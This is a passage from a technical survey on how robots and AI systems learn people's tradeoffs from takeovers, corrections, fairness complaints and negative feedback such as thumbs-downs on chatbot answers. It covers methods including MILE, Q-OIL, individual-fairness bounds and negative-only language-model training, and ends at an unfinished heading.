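Teegavarapu and colleagues had less success with the method. With four people supervising, it failed to learn two simulated tasks within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. The bound also assumes that experts react to the robot's current action, but these researchers had already found that people react more to a lack of progress.

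The larger problem for learning tradeoff weights is that RLIF treats every takeover the same. Suppose a person has w = 2 and a complaint threshold of 1.5 seconds. They take over on path A but not on B or C, because C is only 1 second worse than B. RLIF gives B and C the same reward of zero, so the reward doesn't teach the robot to choose B over C, even though this person prefers B.

### Predicting both when and how people take over

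MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method that provided the threshold model, uses the most evidence. It trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which also serves as an estimate of what the person would do. The other estimates what the person expects the robot to do, because people usually have to decide whether to intervene before they see the robot's next move.

The threshold model needs the difference in value between two actions, which the robot does not know. Korkmaz and Bıyık get around this by assuming that the person chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value). The difference between the logarithms of two probabilities then equals the difference between the two values:

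P(takeover) = average of Φ((log P(person's action) − average log P(expected robot action) − c) / σ)

The outer average covers the actions the person might take, and the inner one covers the actions they might expect from the robot. The policy supplies both probabilities. Training minimises a loss with two equal parts:

loss = 0.5 × timing loss + 0.5 × action loss

The timing loss is the average of −log P(takeover) over the steps where a takeover happened and −log P(no takeover) over the steps where none happened. The action loss is the average of −log P(person's action) over the steps where the person had control.

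Quiet steps train the policy through the timing loss. Suppose the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.6 and the expected robot action a probability of 0.1. If c and σ are both 1, the difference in log probabilities is about 1.8 and the predicted chance of a takeover is 79%. If the person stays quiet, training can improve this poor prediction by making the robot's expected action more probable under the policy, or by revising the estimate of what the person expected.

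Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a simulated moon landing and three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. They compared it with RLIF, HG-DAgger, simply copying the takeovers, and two methods that copy both the person's and the robot's actions but weight them differently. After 15 runs with takeovers, MILE had or tied for the highest success rate in every task. When trained in rounds on the drawer and peg tasks, it matched the simulated expert within ten rounds and then outperformed it.

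These simulated experts took over according to MILE's own model, which favours the method, so the tests with people are more important. In one, a person supervised a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole. The robot could not do the task after learning from 120 demonstrations. With MILE, it succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three trips each, while the copying methods barely improved. In another test, ten people supervised the same task, and MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network with no model of how people decide.

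Korkmaz and Bıyık set MILE's threshold, c, by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, because the logarithms of the probabilities vary in scale. The method therefore can't distinguish a person with strong preferences from one who finds it easy to step in. It also uses only the current situation, which they acknowledge is a limitation, since people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

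### How good are people's own actions during takeovers?

MILE's action loss and HG-DAgger both assume that people know what to do once they have control. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this with about 40,000 steps of takeovers from their eight participants. They divided the time the task would take after each action by the time it would take after the best possible action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in.

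This measure counts only the time needed to finish, so a person who deliberately took a slower route to protect something would look as inefficient as one who fumbled with the controls. The result is a good reason not to treat takeovers as the fastest way to do a task, but it can't show how well people followed their own tradeoffs.

The way researchers simulate people can also change which method looks best. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated people who react to single bad actions, HG-DAgger did relatively well. When they simulated people who step in at random, a different method improved. Their own model, in which people react to stalled progress, produced the same ranking of six methods as the four real supervisors did. Six methods are too few to be conclusive, but the result casts some doubt on the simulated comparisons for RLIF and MILE.

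Their method, Q-OIL, uses takeovers as hints about what to try. The robot earns a task reward when it succeeds, and a small bonus for actions that people took during takeovers. If the bonus were passed back to earlier steps, as rewards usually are in reinforcement learning, the robot would come to value the mistakes that made people step in. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates of value. One includes the bonus for the action itself, and the other covers everything that follows and includes only the task reward. RLIF penalises the step before a takeover and Q-OIL rewards the takeover itself, but neither the penalty nor the bonus depends on how much the person minded what the robot was doing.

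### What the timing of a correction reveals

Wang and colleagues asked whether timing adds anything to the correction itself. They used 3,585 corrections from 120 people who watched a robot arm put blocks into holes of matching colours. A neural network learned to predict when people would step in from seven features of the robot's movement, such as how directly it headed for the goal and how easy its intention was to read. The researchers then combined this prediction with the place and direction of the person's first push:

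P(goal | correction) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(first push | goal)^0.2

The researchers set both exponents by searching for the best balance. With corrections from the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's path, the combination identified the goal more accurately than either source alone. When they included corrections from the last tenth of the path, the first push alone did better than the combination. By then people were usually holding the gripper close to the goal, so its position showed which goal they meant. For the same reason, timing did not improve accuracy once the robot had the position where the person let go.

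Removing the distance to the goal from the seven features generally improved the predictions, so people seem to have reacted more to how the robot moved than to how far it still had to go. This is compatible with the finding that people step in when progress stalls, because a robot can be far from its goal and still make good progress.

In a later paper, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald turned 876 of these corrections into comparisons. They based some on how people corrected the robot, assuming that the corrected path was better than the rest of the planned path. They based others on when people corrected it, assuming that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse, so each moment was better than the next. In an alternative version, they assumed that the behaviour first improved and then declined.

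They fitted a value function to each set of comparisons with a formula similar to the Bradley–Terry model. One version was a weighted sum of features and the other was a neural network. The table shows how far the inferred goals were from the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match. It also shows the networks' average error in predicting how many seconds remained before a correction.

| Comparisons | Goal error, weighted sum | Goal error, neural network | Forecast error, neural network |
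|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected path over planned path, as a whole | 1.70 | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path over planned path, moment by moment | 1.57 | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Each moment before the correction over the next | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Improvement up to a peak, then decline | 2.57 | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The way people corrected the robot was the best source for inferring the goal, and the timing of their corrections was the best source for forecasting corrections. A model that combined the two did well at both tasks, but not significantly better than the best single source at either. Every path in the data contained a correction, so the networks predicted only when it would come, not whether there would be one.

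Weighted sums did poorly, which should concern anyone who wants to learn tradeoff weights. The features described movement, such as its direction and consistency, and people's reactions to movement may not be simple sums of such features. But training also used the true goals, and a neural network can adapt to those more easily than a weighted sum can, which may explain part of the gap between the two. A designer could test whether better features, such as squared distances, close the gap.

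The experimenters decided which hole each block belonged in, so the corrections provide little information about how people's tradeoffs differ. The networks also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data, as one would expect when everyone has the same goal. Both studies analysed recordings, and neither used its results to change a robot's behaviour, so it is still unknown whether better inference from timing leads to better behaviour.

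### Takeovers and large robot models

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers train them on many demonstrations and then use takeovers to fix the remaining mistakes.

*π∗0.6* (2025) trained a model on its own attempts, reward labels and human takeovers to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. People corrected its larger mistakes, and reinforcement learning on its own attempts refined the details. This more than doubled its completions per hour on some of the harder tasks and roughly halved its failures. People still had to label the results, take over and reset the scene.

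Teegavarapu and colleagues used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model that controls two robot arms. In one task, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts, compared with none after the same training without the bonus. In the other, it poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker and succeeded in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 30% without the bonus. With the bonus, people had to control the robot for 18% of the training time instead of 25% in the first task, and 11% instead of 24% in the second.

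*BEE* (2026) comes closer to addressing which aspects of a correction matter. It learns to predict how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent people are in each direction. The robot has to stay close to the predicted correction in directions where people are consistent, but can look for a better movement where they vary. The method averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two alternatives, and needed the fewest takeovers in every real-world task. If people always raise a cup to the same height but vary its sideways position, height probably matters more to them. However, consistency doesn't show how much delay a person would accept for an extra centimetre of height, as a tradeoff weight would, and corrections may also vary because a direction is hard to control.

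Takeovers can also provide comparisons for these models. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the model keeps proposing movements while a person has control. If the person does not accept a proposal when they hand back control, that proposal becomes the rejected option, and the movements the arm made become the preferred one. The preferred option can include movements the robot made after the person let go, so the person did not necessarily choose all of it.

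### Recovering weights or only training a policy

Of these methods, Expert Intervention Learning can recover weights if the designer defines its cost as a weighted sum of named features. The weighted-sum version of Wang and Fitzgerald's value function can too, although it fitted their data poorly. Javdani and colleagues infer a goal and set the cost function by hand. RLIF, MILE, Q-OIL and the methods for large robot models train a policy.

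A policy is often enough for a fixed task, and nobody has to list the features in advance. This helps with tasks like folding laundry, where it's hard to say what good behaviour consists of. But a policy without tradeoff weights is harder to use elsewhere. A robot can use w to work out whether an unfamiliar detour is worth taking, while a policy trained on another desk may not do anything sensible when the choice is new.

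A policy is also harder to adjust. A designer who wants a more cautious robot can raise w, but would need new takeovers to retrain a policy. Policies also make it harder to combine several people's wishes. If one person steers to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, the average of their actions leads straight into it. With weights for both people, we can at least see how much they disagree and choose a compromise.

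A designer can sometimes recover weights from a policy afterwards. MILE assumes that the logarithms of a policy's probabilities reflect values, so a designer could compare them with the features. Suppose a policy chooses between the cup's three whole paths, and takes A 3.5% of the time, B 70.5% and C 26%. The logarithm of B's probability exceeds A's by 3 and C's by 1. Under the original scores, the ratio of these differences should be (3w − 3)/(3 − w). Setting this to 3 gives w = 2, even if the overall scale of the values is wrong.

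With a real robot, the designer would first have to work out how each small movement affects the features of the rest of the path. The probabilities must also be accurate for actions the robot seldom takes, and a wrong value of c could distort them. The designer cannot recover w this way with RLIF, because its rewards for B and C are the same.

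## Learning from complaints that offer no alternative

Corrections and takeovers show a system an alternative, while a complaint alone implies only that a better option exists. In the cup example, an objection to path B rules out only the values of w between 1 and 3. A push onto C would rule out every value below 3, and a push onto A would rule out every value above 1.

The gap this leaves causes problems for methods that act on the middle of the feasible region. If w had to be between 0 and 4, the remaining values would average 2, and a robot using that average would take path B again.

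Robots also learn slowly from bare complaints. Suppose there are 100 possible paths, ordered from the fastest to the most cautious, and a person objects to all but the best one. Each bare complaint eliminates one path, so the robot may need 99 of them. If the person adds "too close" or "too slow", the robot can start in the middle and discard about half of the remaining paths each time, so six complaints are always enough. A complaint that offers no alternative can therefore still be useful if it shows which way the system erred. A designer could collect this information by replacing a single complaint button with one for "too close" and one for "too slow".

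### A regulator who cannot state the rule

The best-developed theory of such complaints comes from research on fairness. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) describes a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot put the rule into numbers. Suppose a bank can make one loan per round, and k people apply each time. The bank knows d features of each applicant, such as income and debt. It assigns each applicant a probability of getting the loan, then draws one applicant according to those probabilities. An applicant's expected value to the bank is a weighted sum of the features, and the bank has to learn the weights from the loans it makes.

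The regulator wants similar people to have similar chances, a definition of fairness that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012:

difference between two applicants' probabilities ≤ distance between the applicants

The distance measures how different the two people are for the purposes of this decision. Only the regulator has a sense of it. After each round, the regulator lists every pair of applicants for whom the bank broke the rule, but doesn't say by how much.

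Gillen and colleagues assume that the distance follows a formula known as the Mahalanobis distance. In a simple case with two features, it is:

distance² = g₁ × (difference in income)² + g₂ × (difference in debt)²

The full formula also multiplies differences in one feature by differences in another, so it has d² weights. These weights determine how far a difference in income or debt justifies different treatment. A complaint about a pair of people implies that the distance between them is smaller than the difference in their probabilities, so it cuts the feasible region just as a correction does.

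In each round, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It guesses the squared distance between every two applicants and takes the square root.
2. It finds the probabilities with the highest expected value for the bank, subject to the fairness rule with the guessed distances.
3. It draws an applicant and uses the outcome to improve its estimates of applicants' value.
4. For each pair on the regulator's list, it records that the guessed distance was too large.
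5. For each pair that is not on the list, it checks whether the difference in probabilities was exactly as large as the guess allowed. If so, it records that the guess was not too large. Otherwise it records nothing.

The last step covers pairs whose probabilities were closer together than the guess required. The regulator's silence about these pairs is no evidence about the guess, because the bank did not use the full gap the guess allowed. An error in such a guess also does no harm, because the guess did not limit the bank's choice.

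Suppose the same two applicants return every round, the first is more valuable to the bank, and the true distance between them is 0.2. To keep the numbers simple, the algorithm in this example guesses the distance instead of its square.

| Round | Guessed distance | Applicants' chances | Regulator | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% and 25% | Complains | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 62.5% and 37.5% | Complains | 0 to 0.25 |
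| 3 | 0.125 | 56% and 44% | Silent | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 59% and 41% | Silent | 0.1875 to 0.25 |

After ten rounds, the range is less than 0.001 wide. The algorithm has to learn from rounds without a complaint as well as from rounds with one. If it learned only from complaints, its guess could never rise again after falling too low, and the bank would keep treating the two applicants more alike than the regulator requires.

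### Why a few complaints are enough

Each answer halves the range when only one distance is unknown, but with many weights the algorithm has to cut a region in many dimensions. It uses a search method from *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu, 2016). The method relies on an old result in geometry that any cut through the centroid, or balance point, of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume (about 37%) on each side. Such a cut therefore removes at least that much of the region whichever answer comes back, and after 20 such answers at most about 0.01% is left.

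A small region can still be long and thin. For example, g₁ might be known to within 0.001 while g₂ could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The region then has a tiny area, but the guess for two applicants with different debts could be far off. Lobel and colleagues therefore stop counting a direction once the region is narrow enough in it, and measure the volume only across the other directions. Each answered guess that is wrong by more than ε removes a fixed share of that volume. The volume can't fall below a minimum, because the region is still wide in every direction that counts, so the number of such wrong guesses grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. No method can do much better, because the problem may consist of a separate search for every weight.

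Gillen and colleagues run one search for each pair of positions among the k applicants, and each search has d² weights to learn. This gives the limit on violations:

violations larger than ε ≤ constant × k² × d² × log(d × size of the true weights / ε)

For a fixed ε, this limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds T at all. The logarithm of T enters because of the regret, which compares the bank's results with those of the best policy that always obeys the regulator's rule. With high probability:

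regret ≤ constant × (limit on violations + k³ × ε × T + d × √T × log T)

The middle term is the effect of small errors in the guessed distances, which the bank may incur in every round. To keep this term from growing, the designer sets ε to 1/(k³T), and the limit on violations then grows with log T. The regret grows roughly with √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The √T in the regret comes from learning applicants' value from noisy outcomes, not from the complaints. If the bank knew their value in advance, regret would also grow only logarithmically. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of applicants' value, so that it tries applicants it has little data on, but it keeps its guesses about distance near the middle of the feasible region. An optimistic guess about distance would lie at the edge of that region, where a complaint might rule out almost none of it.

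These guarantees cover the bank's decisions, not the weights. If all applicants have similar debts, g₂ may stay unknown, as in the earlier examples of features that never differ.

### Without a formula for similarity

People's sense of who is similar may not follow any formula, and it may change over time. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) allows for both. In each round, the system predicts an outcome for k people, such as whether they will repay a loan, and later learns everyone's actual outcome. If any two people's predictions differ by more than their distance (how different the auditor considers them) plus a tolerance α, the auditor names one such pair.

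Bechavod and colleagues turn each complaint into invented training examples. Suppose the auditor objects that the system gives one applicant an 80% chance of approval and another 40%. The algorithm adds C examples in which the first applicant defaults and C in which the second repays. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the real and invented examples together, which pulls the two predictions closer. In effect, it minimises:

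loss = prediction errors + C × (difference between the two predictions in the complaint)

So C is a tradeoff weight between accuracy and fairness. The designer sets it in advance, based on the number of people per round and the size of the violations that matter, rather than learning it from the complaints.

Without a formula, the algorithm learns much less from each complaint. It can't tell from the objection to 80% and 40% whether 70% and 40% would have been acceptable, and it can't use that objection to estimate the distance between any other two people. The limit on violations grows with √T instead of log T.

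Even this limit needs an extra assumption, which Bechavod and colleagues added when they corrected an error in their original proof. On the rounds without violations, at least one policy that is always fair must make no more errors than the algorithm does. Otherwise the algorithm's low error on those rounds could offset its violations in the combined loss. They expect the assumption to hold when the people in each round resemble those in other rounds, which seems reasonable for a large bank but less so during an economic crisis.

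When people are drawn at random from one population, complaints about some of them also protect others. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies the system has used treats almost every pair in that population acceptably, and that the exceptions become rarer and smaller as T grows.

### Hidden outcomes and panels of auditors

A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, Bechavod and Roth (2022) deal with this by assigning a fixed loss of ½ to every rejection. Accepting an applicant has a loss of 0 if they repay and 1 if they default, so accepting instead of rejecting lowers the loss by ½ for a good applicant and raises it by ½ for a bad one. If the bank could see every outcome and each wrong prediction had a loss of 1, both differences would be 1. Halving all the differences doesn't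 change which policy is best, so the bank can compare policies without knowing whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

Bechavod and Roth also replace the single auditor with a panel whose members may disagree. A violation counts if at least a share γ of the panel objects to the same pair. Suppose five auditors would accept differences of up to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 between two applicants, and γ is 60%. Three auditors must then object, which happens exactly when the difference exceeds 0.3. The panel's verdict on this pair therefore always matches that of the auditor with the limit of 0.3, though another auditor may be decisive for another pair. This allows Bechavod and Roth to analyse a panel as if it were one auditor, but the choice of γ still determines whose standard the system learns.

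*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) extends this to any rule under which an extra objection can never cancel a violation. For example, a violation might count if one particular expert objects or if four of the five auditors do. Each pair still has one decisive auditor.

Bechavod also replaces the fixed C with a weight λ that generally rises after a complaint and shrinks slightly in rounds without one. Of these methods, this comes closest to learning a tradeoff weight between two goals from complaints alone. But λ reflects how heavily the algorithm must weight fairness to satisfy the auditors, which is not the same as how much accuracy anyone would give up for fairness.

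The table compares how fast the limits grow. The last column applies the growth rate for violations to a million rounds and leaves out all other factors.

| Method | Outcomes the system sees | Regret | Violations | Violations at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillen and colleagues | The chosen person's | √T | log T | 14 |
| Bechavod and colleagues, with the extra assumption | Everyone's | √T | √T | 1,000 |
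| Bechavod | Everyone's | √T | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| Bechavod and Roth | Accepted people's | T^(4/5) | T^(4/5) | 63,000 |
| Bechavod | Accepted people's | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) | 100,000 |

Bechavod and Roth's result looks better on violations than Bechavod's last result, but their method has to track every candidate policy separately, which is impractical when there are many. In their practical version, violations grow at a rate of T^(41/45), where T is the number of rounds, or about 290,000 violations in a million rounds.

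The table omits factors that can be very large. In Bechavod's result for accepted people, one such factor is k^(9/2), which is about 32,000 for ten applicants per round. With that factor included, the limit exceeds T, the number of rounds, until T reaches about 10²⁷, so it provides no guarantee in practice. The algorithm may do far better than this worst-case limit, but all four papers are theoretical and report no measurements. Bechavod also leaves open how many violations are unavoidable.

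### What happens when the auditor misses violations

All four guarantees assume a vigilant auditor, who objects whenever there is a violation beyond the agreed tolerance. Gillen and colleagues' method requires a complete list of violations after every round, while Bechavod and colleagues' requires only one pair. Panels add work because, as Bechavod points out, each member generally has to list all their objections unless a member can veto a decision alone. If each reported only one pair, three auditors could all object to the same pair but name different ones, and the system would not detect their agreement. With ten applicants, every auditor has 45 pairs to check.

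Suppose the regulator misses half the violations at random. In the example with two applicants, the first guess of 0.5 breaks the rule, but the regulator has an even chance of missing it. If it does, the algorithm records that the guess was not too large and narrows the range to between 0.5 and 1. This excludes the true distance of 0.2, and no later complaint can bring it back. From then on, every guess is a violation that the regulator reports half the time, so the guess drifts to a random point between 0.5 and 1. In a million rounds, the bank breaks the rule a million times, despite receiving about 500,000 complaints.

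If the regulator does report the first violation, the second guess of 0.25 carries the same risk.

| What the regulator reports | Probability | Amount by which the bank ends up exceeding the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the first violation | 50% | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Reports the first but misses the second | 25% | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Reports both | 25% | At most 0.05 |

Bechavod and colleagues' method is less fragile because it does not treat silence as evidence that a difference is acceptable. When the auditor misses a violation, the method simply adds no invented examples. If the auditor misses half the violations at random, the designer can compensate with a larger C. The method fails if the misses follow a pattern. For example, if the auditor notices unfair differences between city applicants but never between rural ones, no invented example will concern two rural applicants, and the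 system may treat them unfairly in every round.

Some search methods tolerate wrong answers. According to *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (2020), earlier methods perform poorly with even a few people who do not behave as the model assumes. The paper offers two algorithms whose performance declines gradually as the number of such people grows. Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, keep a score for every candidate set of weights instead of deleting those that conflict with an answer. For one way of counting errors, they reach the best possible limit:

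regret ≤ constant × (number of wrong answers + d × log(1/ε))

If a regulator misses five violations in total, the effect is small. But if the regulator always misses half, the number of wrong answers grows with the number of violations, which is what the designer wanted to limit, and the formula no longer guarantees logarithmic growth.

A designer who knows that the regulator catches each violation with probability one half could instead repeat every guess for ten rounds before treating silence as approval, stopping early if the regulator complains. The chance that the regulator misses the same violation ten times in a row is less than 0.1%. This works only if similar applicants keep returning and each miss is independent of the others. A regulator who cannot see a certain kind of unfairness will never complain about it, however many times the designer repeats the guess.

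## Training language models on negative feedback alone

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is a bare complaint. Developers can train the chatbot directly on such complaints by making the rejected answers less probable. Like most of the methods for learning from takeovers, this changes the system's behaviour without estimating tradeoff weights. So if complaints about refusals make a chatbot less cautious, the developer has to test it to find out how it now balances helpfulness against caution.

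### Where the lost probability goes

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the Bradley–Terry model. For simplicity, we treat whole answers as the options. Suppose that a chatbot, when asked about combining two medicines, gives a full answer 70% of the time, an answer with a warning 20% of the time, and a refusal 10% of the time.

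The obvious way to train on a complaint is to lower the logarithm of the rejected answer's probability. Each training step then changes the scores as follows:

rejected answer's score: falls by step size × (1 − its probability)

any other answer's score: rises by step size × that answer's probability

The answers that were already most probable therefore gain the most. The table shows the effect of a single complaint with a step size of 1.

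| | Full answer | Answer with a warning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any complaint | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After a complaint about the full answer | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| After a complaint about the refusal | 83% | 14% | 2% |

The complaint about the refusal also makes the answer with a warning less probable, although nobody objected to that answer. Training on the same complaint twice more lowers its probability below 4% and raises the full answer's to 96%. The user may have wanted the answer with a warning but complained only about the refusal, so the chatbot's existing tendencies determined which of the other two answers became more probable.

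When training lowers the probability of a rejected option, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other option was already the most probable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. The effect is stronger when the rejected option was already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers.

This kind of training also has no natural end, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. Training on a stored complaint keeps pushing the scores apart long after the chatbot has stopped giving the rejected answer. All the answers depend on the same network, so continued training can damage unrelated abilities, and in a full collapse the model produces useless text.

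### Anchoring the model to its original behaviour

The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, showed that this penalty follows from the goal of learning from failures. They start with a model that imitates the original's answers in proportion to how likely each is to succeed. They then replace the probability of success with one minus the probability of failure. The new model should therefore imitate everything the original does, minus its failures. Training maximises:

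α × average log P(accepted answer) − (1 − α) × average log P(rejected answer) − β × distance from the original model

Training uses only accepted answers when α is 1 and only rejected ones when α is 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the new model and the original. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows without limit if the new model stops giving answers that the original often gave. The designer chooses β, which sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the original.

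In the medicine example, suppose users reject every refusal and no other answer, and α is 0. Refusals make up 10% of the original model's answers, so the exact derivation sets β to 1/0.1 = 10. The best model then never refuses. It gives the full answer 78% of the time and the answer with a warning 22% of the time, which keeps their original ratio of 7 to 2. With β at 20, the anchor is too strong and 5% of the answers are still refusals. With β below 1, the complaints outweigh the anchor and probability concentrates on the full answer again.

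The right β therefore depends on how many of the original model's answers are bad, which varies from prompt to prompt. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use one value for all prompts to keep the method simple. In their language-model experiments, training was stable when β exceeded 1 − α. In simulated robot control, learning from rejections without an anchor could quickly collapse. Learning from accepted examples needed no anchor.

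Rejections can help a lot when most of the data are bad. Abdolmaleki and colleagues took 140,000 recorded attempts by a robot arm to stack objects, and labelled the actions in 40,000 of them as good or bad. A robot that imitated everything earned a reward of 24. Extra training on the good actions raised the reward only to 26, while training against the bad ones raised it to 77. Doing both raised it to 93. The researchers acknowledge that they built the dataset in a way that made the effect strong.

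They also trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 500,000 prompts. It could learn from rejections alone, but it learned faster from acceptances and rejections together. With both, it was competitive with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. However, the rejections came from a reward model trained on human comparisons, not from user complaints. The reward model ranked four answers to each prompt, and the bottom two counted as rejected. A rejection therefore carried more information than a thumbs-down, because it meant the answer was worse than other answers to the same prompt.

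### Using the model's own answers as the alternative

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, had a different reason for avoiding positive examples. They found that the preferred answers in a popular safety dataset were often only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. Training on such pairs can teach a model to produce harmful text. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization, keeps the human-labelled bad answers and replaces each preferred answer with several that the model writes itself:

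loss = −log σ(β × average log ratio of the model's own answers − α × log ratio of the rejected answer)

A log ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the original. The function σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula is the same as DPO's, except that it uses an average over 11 answers in place of the single preferred one, so one bad answer among the 11 does little harm.

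Duan and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Separate reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| DPO on about 14,000 human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO on the full dataset, with 23 times as many labels | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40% |
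| DPO on bad answers paired with the model's own | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| Duan and colleagues' method | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| The same, without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |

The method reduced harmfulness more than any paired method, but this depended on the instructions that Duan and colleagues gave the model when it wrote its own answers. The instructions included moral guidance, and without them the training barely reduced harmfulness (last row). The human labels were all negative, but the model was also given a description of good behaviour through these instructions.

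Training on negative feedback alone also reduced helpfulness. In a later test with a different model, Duan and colleagues added high-quality positive examples that GPT-4o had filtered. Helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35. This model needed good examples to become more helpful, although bad examples were enough to teach it what to avoid.

### Penalising only wrong answers in mathematics

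Negative feedback alone worked well in a setting where a program can check every answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The models attempted each problem eight times, a program marked the attempts, and training used only the wrong ones. The table gives results for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on a standard test. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that use both right and wrong answers.

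| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with correct answers at one tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Penalties worked here because the model could already solve almost every problem within 256 attempts, so a correct answer nearly always had some probability that could grow. Training on correct answers made the model concentrate on solutions it had already found, which made its answers somewhat less varied.

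Zhu and colleagues used no anchor to the original model. Their training is less prone to runaway penalties because it uses fresh attempts, so a mistake disappears from the data once the model stops making it. The formula for the scores also helps, because it lowers a token's score in proportion to one minus the token's probability. A token that the model is almost certain of, such as a routine piece of grammar, therefore barely changes when it appears in a wrong answer.

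This protection wears off with further training, as Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on wrong answers alone. Giving correct answers a small weight, as in the last row, prevented the decline.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that the result does not hold for all of them. For a model specialised in mathematics, training on wrong answers alone roughly matched standard training when the model had 32 attempts. Training a second model on only correct or only wrong answers damaged its reasoning. A third, trained on wrong answers alone, made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. Of the weightings Tang and colleagues tried on the mathematics model, the best gave correct answers half the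 weight of wrong ones.

### What causes the collapse

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traced much of the instability to a few penalties. The researchers took a training method that collapsed and looked for the smallest change that would stabilise it. Blocking penalties on tokens whose probability had already dropped by more than a set amount was enough. These harmful penalties made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A looser limit did not prevent the collapse.

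*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies training in which the penalised answers come from an older version of the model. Tokens that the current model would almost never choose are an early warning of collapse, but blocking the penalties on those tokens doesn't prevent it. Later tokens contribute more to the collapse because they continue a text that the current model would no longer write.

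This is a particular problem for user complaints, which are nearly always about an older version of the chatbot. The chatbot may change several times while a developer collects a month of thumbs-downs. Users cannot re-read every answer after each update, whereas a program that checks mathematics can mark new attempts immediately.

### Why a thumbs-down differs from a wrong answer

A program that checks mathematics marks every attempt by the same standard, so an answer it doesn't penalize is correct, whatever the user's priorities. Chatbot users pass over most answers without comment, and their silence is much harder to interpret. The mathematics task also has only one goal, getting the right answer, so the results of Zhu and colleagues don't show how to balance two.

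Comparisons avoid a further problem. Suppose a user's satisfaction is the sum of three things:

satisfaction = quality of the answer + effect of the prompt + effect of the user's mood

In comparison-based RLHF, a person sees two answers to the same prompt at the same moment, so the last two terms are the same for both answers and cancel. DPO depends on this cancellation because the reward it infers contains an unknown term for each prompt, and only subtracting one answer's reward from the other's removes it. A thumbs-down shows only that the total was low, and any of the three terms could be responsible.

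Suppose a chatbot gives short answers to tax questions and long answers to requests for recipes. Users reject 20% of the tax answers and 2% of the recipes because tax is harder. A model trained on these complaints may learn to write longer answers. But if the same users saw a short and a long answer to the same tax question, they might prefer the short one. A developer can reduce this problem by randomly varying the length of answers to similar questions, so that differences in prompts and users' moods average out.

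### Complaints found in conversation

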